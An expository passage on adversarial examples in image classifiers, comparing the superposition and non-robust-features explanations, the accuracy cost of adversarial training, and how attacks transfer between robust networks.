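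In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of four ImageNet ResNet-18s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with increasingly large perturbations. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error for a given number of entries. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate.

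Projected gradient descent also increased the average number of active dictionary entries in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But a single sign step raised it only to 128, and single-step attacks also fool networks. A dictionary fitted to ordinary images may also need more entries for any unusual input, adversarial or not.

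The rebuilding error is also an indirect measure. Activations that vary in fewer directions may be easier to rebuild, but Stevinson's experiments linked fewer directions with more interference. Gorton and Lewis could reduce superposition directly only in toy networks, which made those networks more robust. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

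### Average-case and worst-case brittleness

Under both accounts, a network can work well on ordinary images and fail badly under attack. A feature's usefulness is an average over unaltered images, while its robust usefulness assumes the worst permitted change to each image. Similarly, interference can be small among the few features that a normal photograph activates but large for a combination that an attacker chooses.

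Tests with random changes are a poor measure of a classifier's resistance to an attacker. Universal perturbations, for example, change most of CaffeNet's labels, while random noise within the same size limit changes few. Nakkiran's black-and-white classifier is a more extreme case, since it was trained on images containing pixel noise ten times as large as the perturbation that defeated it.

A feature that an attacker can reverse can still be useful for classifying ordinary photographs, as the relabelling experiment shows. Engstrom's group also points to an experiment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer in which networks learned to classify images from their fine, high-frequency detail alone, which looks meaningless to people. The group agrees with them that perturbations limited by a norm are only a small part of what a network should withstand. A network could resist all of these and still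 fail on images taken in fog or unfamiliar lighting.

Gorton and Lewis describe ordinary training informally as reducing average interference, and adversarial training as reducing the worst interference. The corresponding formula for adversarial training is

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over v of L(θ, x + v, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. For every batch of images, the program first looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. A feature that the attacker can reverse now increases the loss, so training has a reason to give it less weight.

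### What adversarial training changes in the features

Ilyas's group worked out the effect exactly for two classes whose images form bell-shaped clusters. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the class average divided by the variance. Suppose one class has averages of 2 and 0.2 in two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.0025, and the other class has the opposite averages. The weights are 2 and 80, so an average image from the first class scores 2 × 2 + 80 × 0.2 = 20. Lowering its second value by 0.3 reduces the score by 24, to −4, which changes the label.

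Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the narrow direction had a higher variance. If it raised both variances by 0.25, the weights would be 1.6 and about 0.8. The same image would score about 3.4, and the same perturbation would lower the score by only 0.24. The classifier has mostly stopped using a direction that was very informative on ordinary images, which is one reason robustness can reduce accuracy.

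Crawford's group found the same trade-off in ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. They also repeated another of Ilyas's experiments, meant to put robust features into the training images. For each image x, they start from an unrelated image and alter it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer produces nearly the same activations for it as for x. They then give the altered image x's label and train a new network on such images in the ordinary way.

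| Training | Unaltered images | Budget of 3 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on the altered images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Ordinary training on the altered images gave the network real robustness to small perturbations, which supports Ilyas's claim that vulnerability depends partly on the data. Almost none of that robustness remained at a perturbation budget of 8. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at that budget used features the network shared with similarly trained networks, rather than flaws unique to it. They infer that the network had built new non-robust features from images meant to contain only robust ones. Robust features may therefore not be a fixed part of an image that a program can isolate, because what a network learns also depends on how it combines the pixels.

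Adversarial training affected the features that networks share as well as the faults specific to one network. Crawford's group estimated that substantially changing the shared features takes a perturbation of at least about 3 steps on the 0–255 scale in the ordinary network and about 13 in the adversarially trained one. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the network-specific faults but left the estimate for shared features at about 3.

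The most robust networks still fail often. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and other strong attacks. Its top network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reaches 75.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.7% at a budget of 8. On the easier CIFAR-10, a 2019 network with 59.5% robust accuracy ranks only 36th, so networks have improved considerably since then. For ImageNet at a budget of 4, Reznik and colleagues measured 40.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a widened ResNet-50 from 2020, compared with 70.5% on unaltered images. A ConvNeXt from 2023 reached 53.6% under AutoAttack and 75.0% on unaltered images.

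These figures understate how much robustness reduces accuracy, because newer architectures are more accurate with any training. *VanillaBench* (2026) therefore compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same underlying architecture. In Crawford's test, which used the same architecture for both, robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about six percentage points.

### Robust networks share weaknesses

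Adversarial training can also make networks fail in more similar ways. Wang and colleagues measured this with sensitivity maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026). Each map marks a pixel value as 0 if the gradient of the loss was very small, and otherwise as +1 or −1 according to the gradient's sign.

The average cosine similarity between two networks' maps was consistently positive when both networks had adversarial training. It was near zero when either had ordinary training, much like the gradient cosines in Liu's tests.

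Transfer followed the same pattern. The table gives attack success on the adversarially trained networks at a budget of 4, using only images that every network had labelled correctly.

| Receiving network | Direct attack | Attack from the other three robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 6.8% to 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.4% to 2.2% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 7.4% to 13.6% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 3.6% to 5.4% |

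Perturbations transferred between robust networks were 10% to 32% as successful as direct attacks. Transfer between ordinary networks was weaker on average, although direct attacks on them almost always succeed. Robust networks therefore share more of their remaining weaknesses, but at this budget each transferred attack still failed on more than 86% of the images. OPS, the strongest transfer method in the 2026 benchmark, did hardly any better between robust networks than plain projected gradient descent.

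The group found a similar pattern in image encoders connected to a language model that answers questions about pictures. Perturbations made with an ordinary CLIP encoder changed correct answers to wrong ones on at most 0.6% of pictures when the system used a robust encoder. The rate was 6% to 12% when the perturbations were made with one robust encoder and the system used another.

Transfer was much stronger between purifiers, which try to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Perturbations computed through one purifier succeeded on 58% to 96% of images against systems that used one of eight other purifiers. All these systems had the same ResNet-50 classifier behind the purifier, so part of the transfer must come from the classifier. The shared classifier can't explain all of it, because perturbations computed through a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7% to 13% of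 the time against four purifiers based on image generators.

These findings partly fit Ilyas's account. If adversarial training discourages networks from using features that an attacker can easily reverse, robust networks have fewer useful features available and are more likely to depend on the same ones. A perturbation strong enough to damage one of those features should then affect several networks.

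The near-zero similarity between ordinary networks is harder to explain, because under Ilyas's account they share non-robust features too. However, two networks could respond to the same texture without being sensitive to the same individual pixels, and the maps would not show this. Weak alignment can also be enough for transfer at larger budgets, where perturbations transfer between ordinary networks much more often. At a budget of 4, the low transfer between ordinary ImageNet networks suggests that features common to different architectures are only a small part of what an attacker can exploit.

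Superposition could also explain why the robust networks are similar. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced interference in their toy networks, which may leave fewer workable arrangements of features. In Stevinson's synthetic networks, similar arrangements led to high transfer. Wang's maps can't distinguish this explanation from Ilyas's, because they record sensitivity to pixels, not the overlap between internal features.
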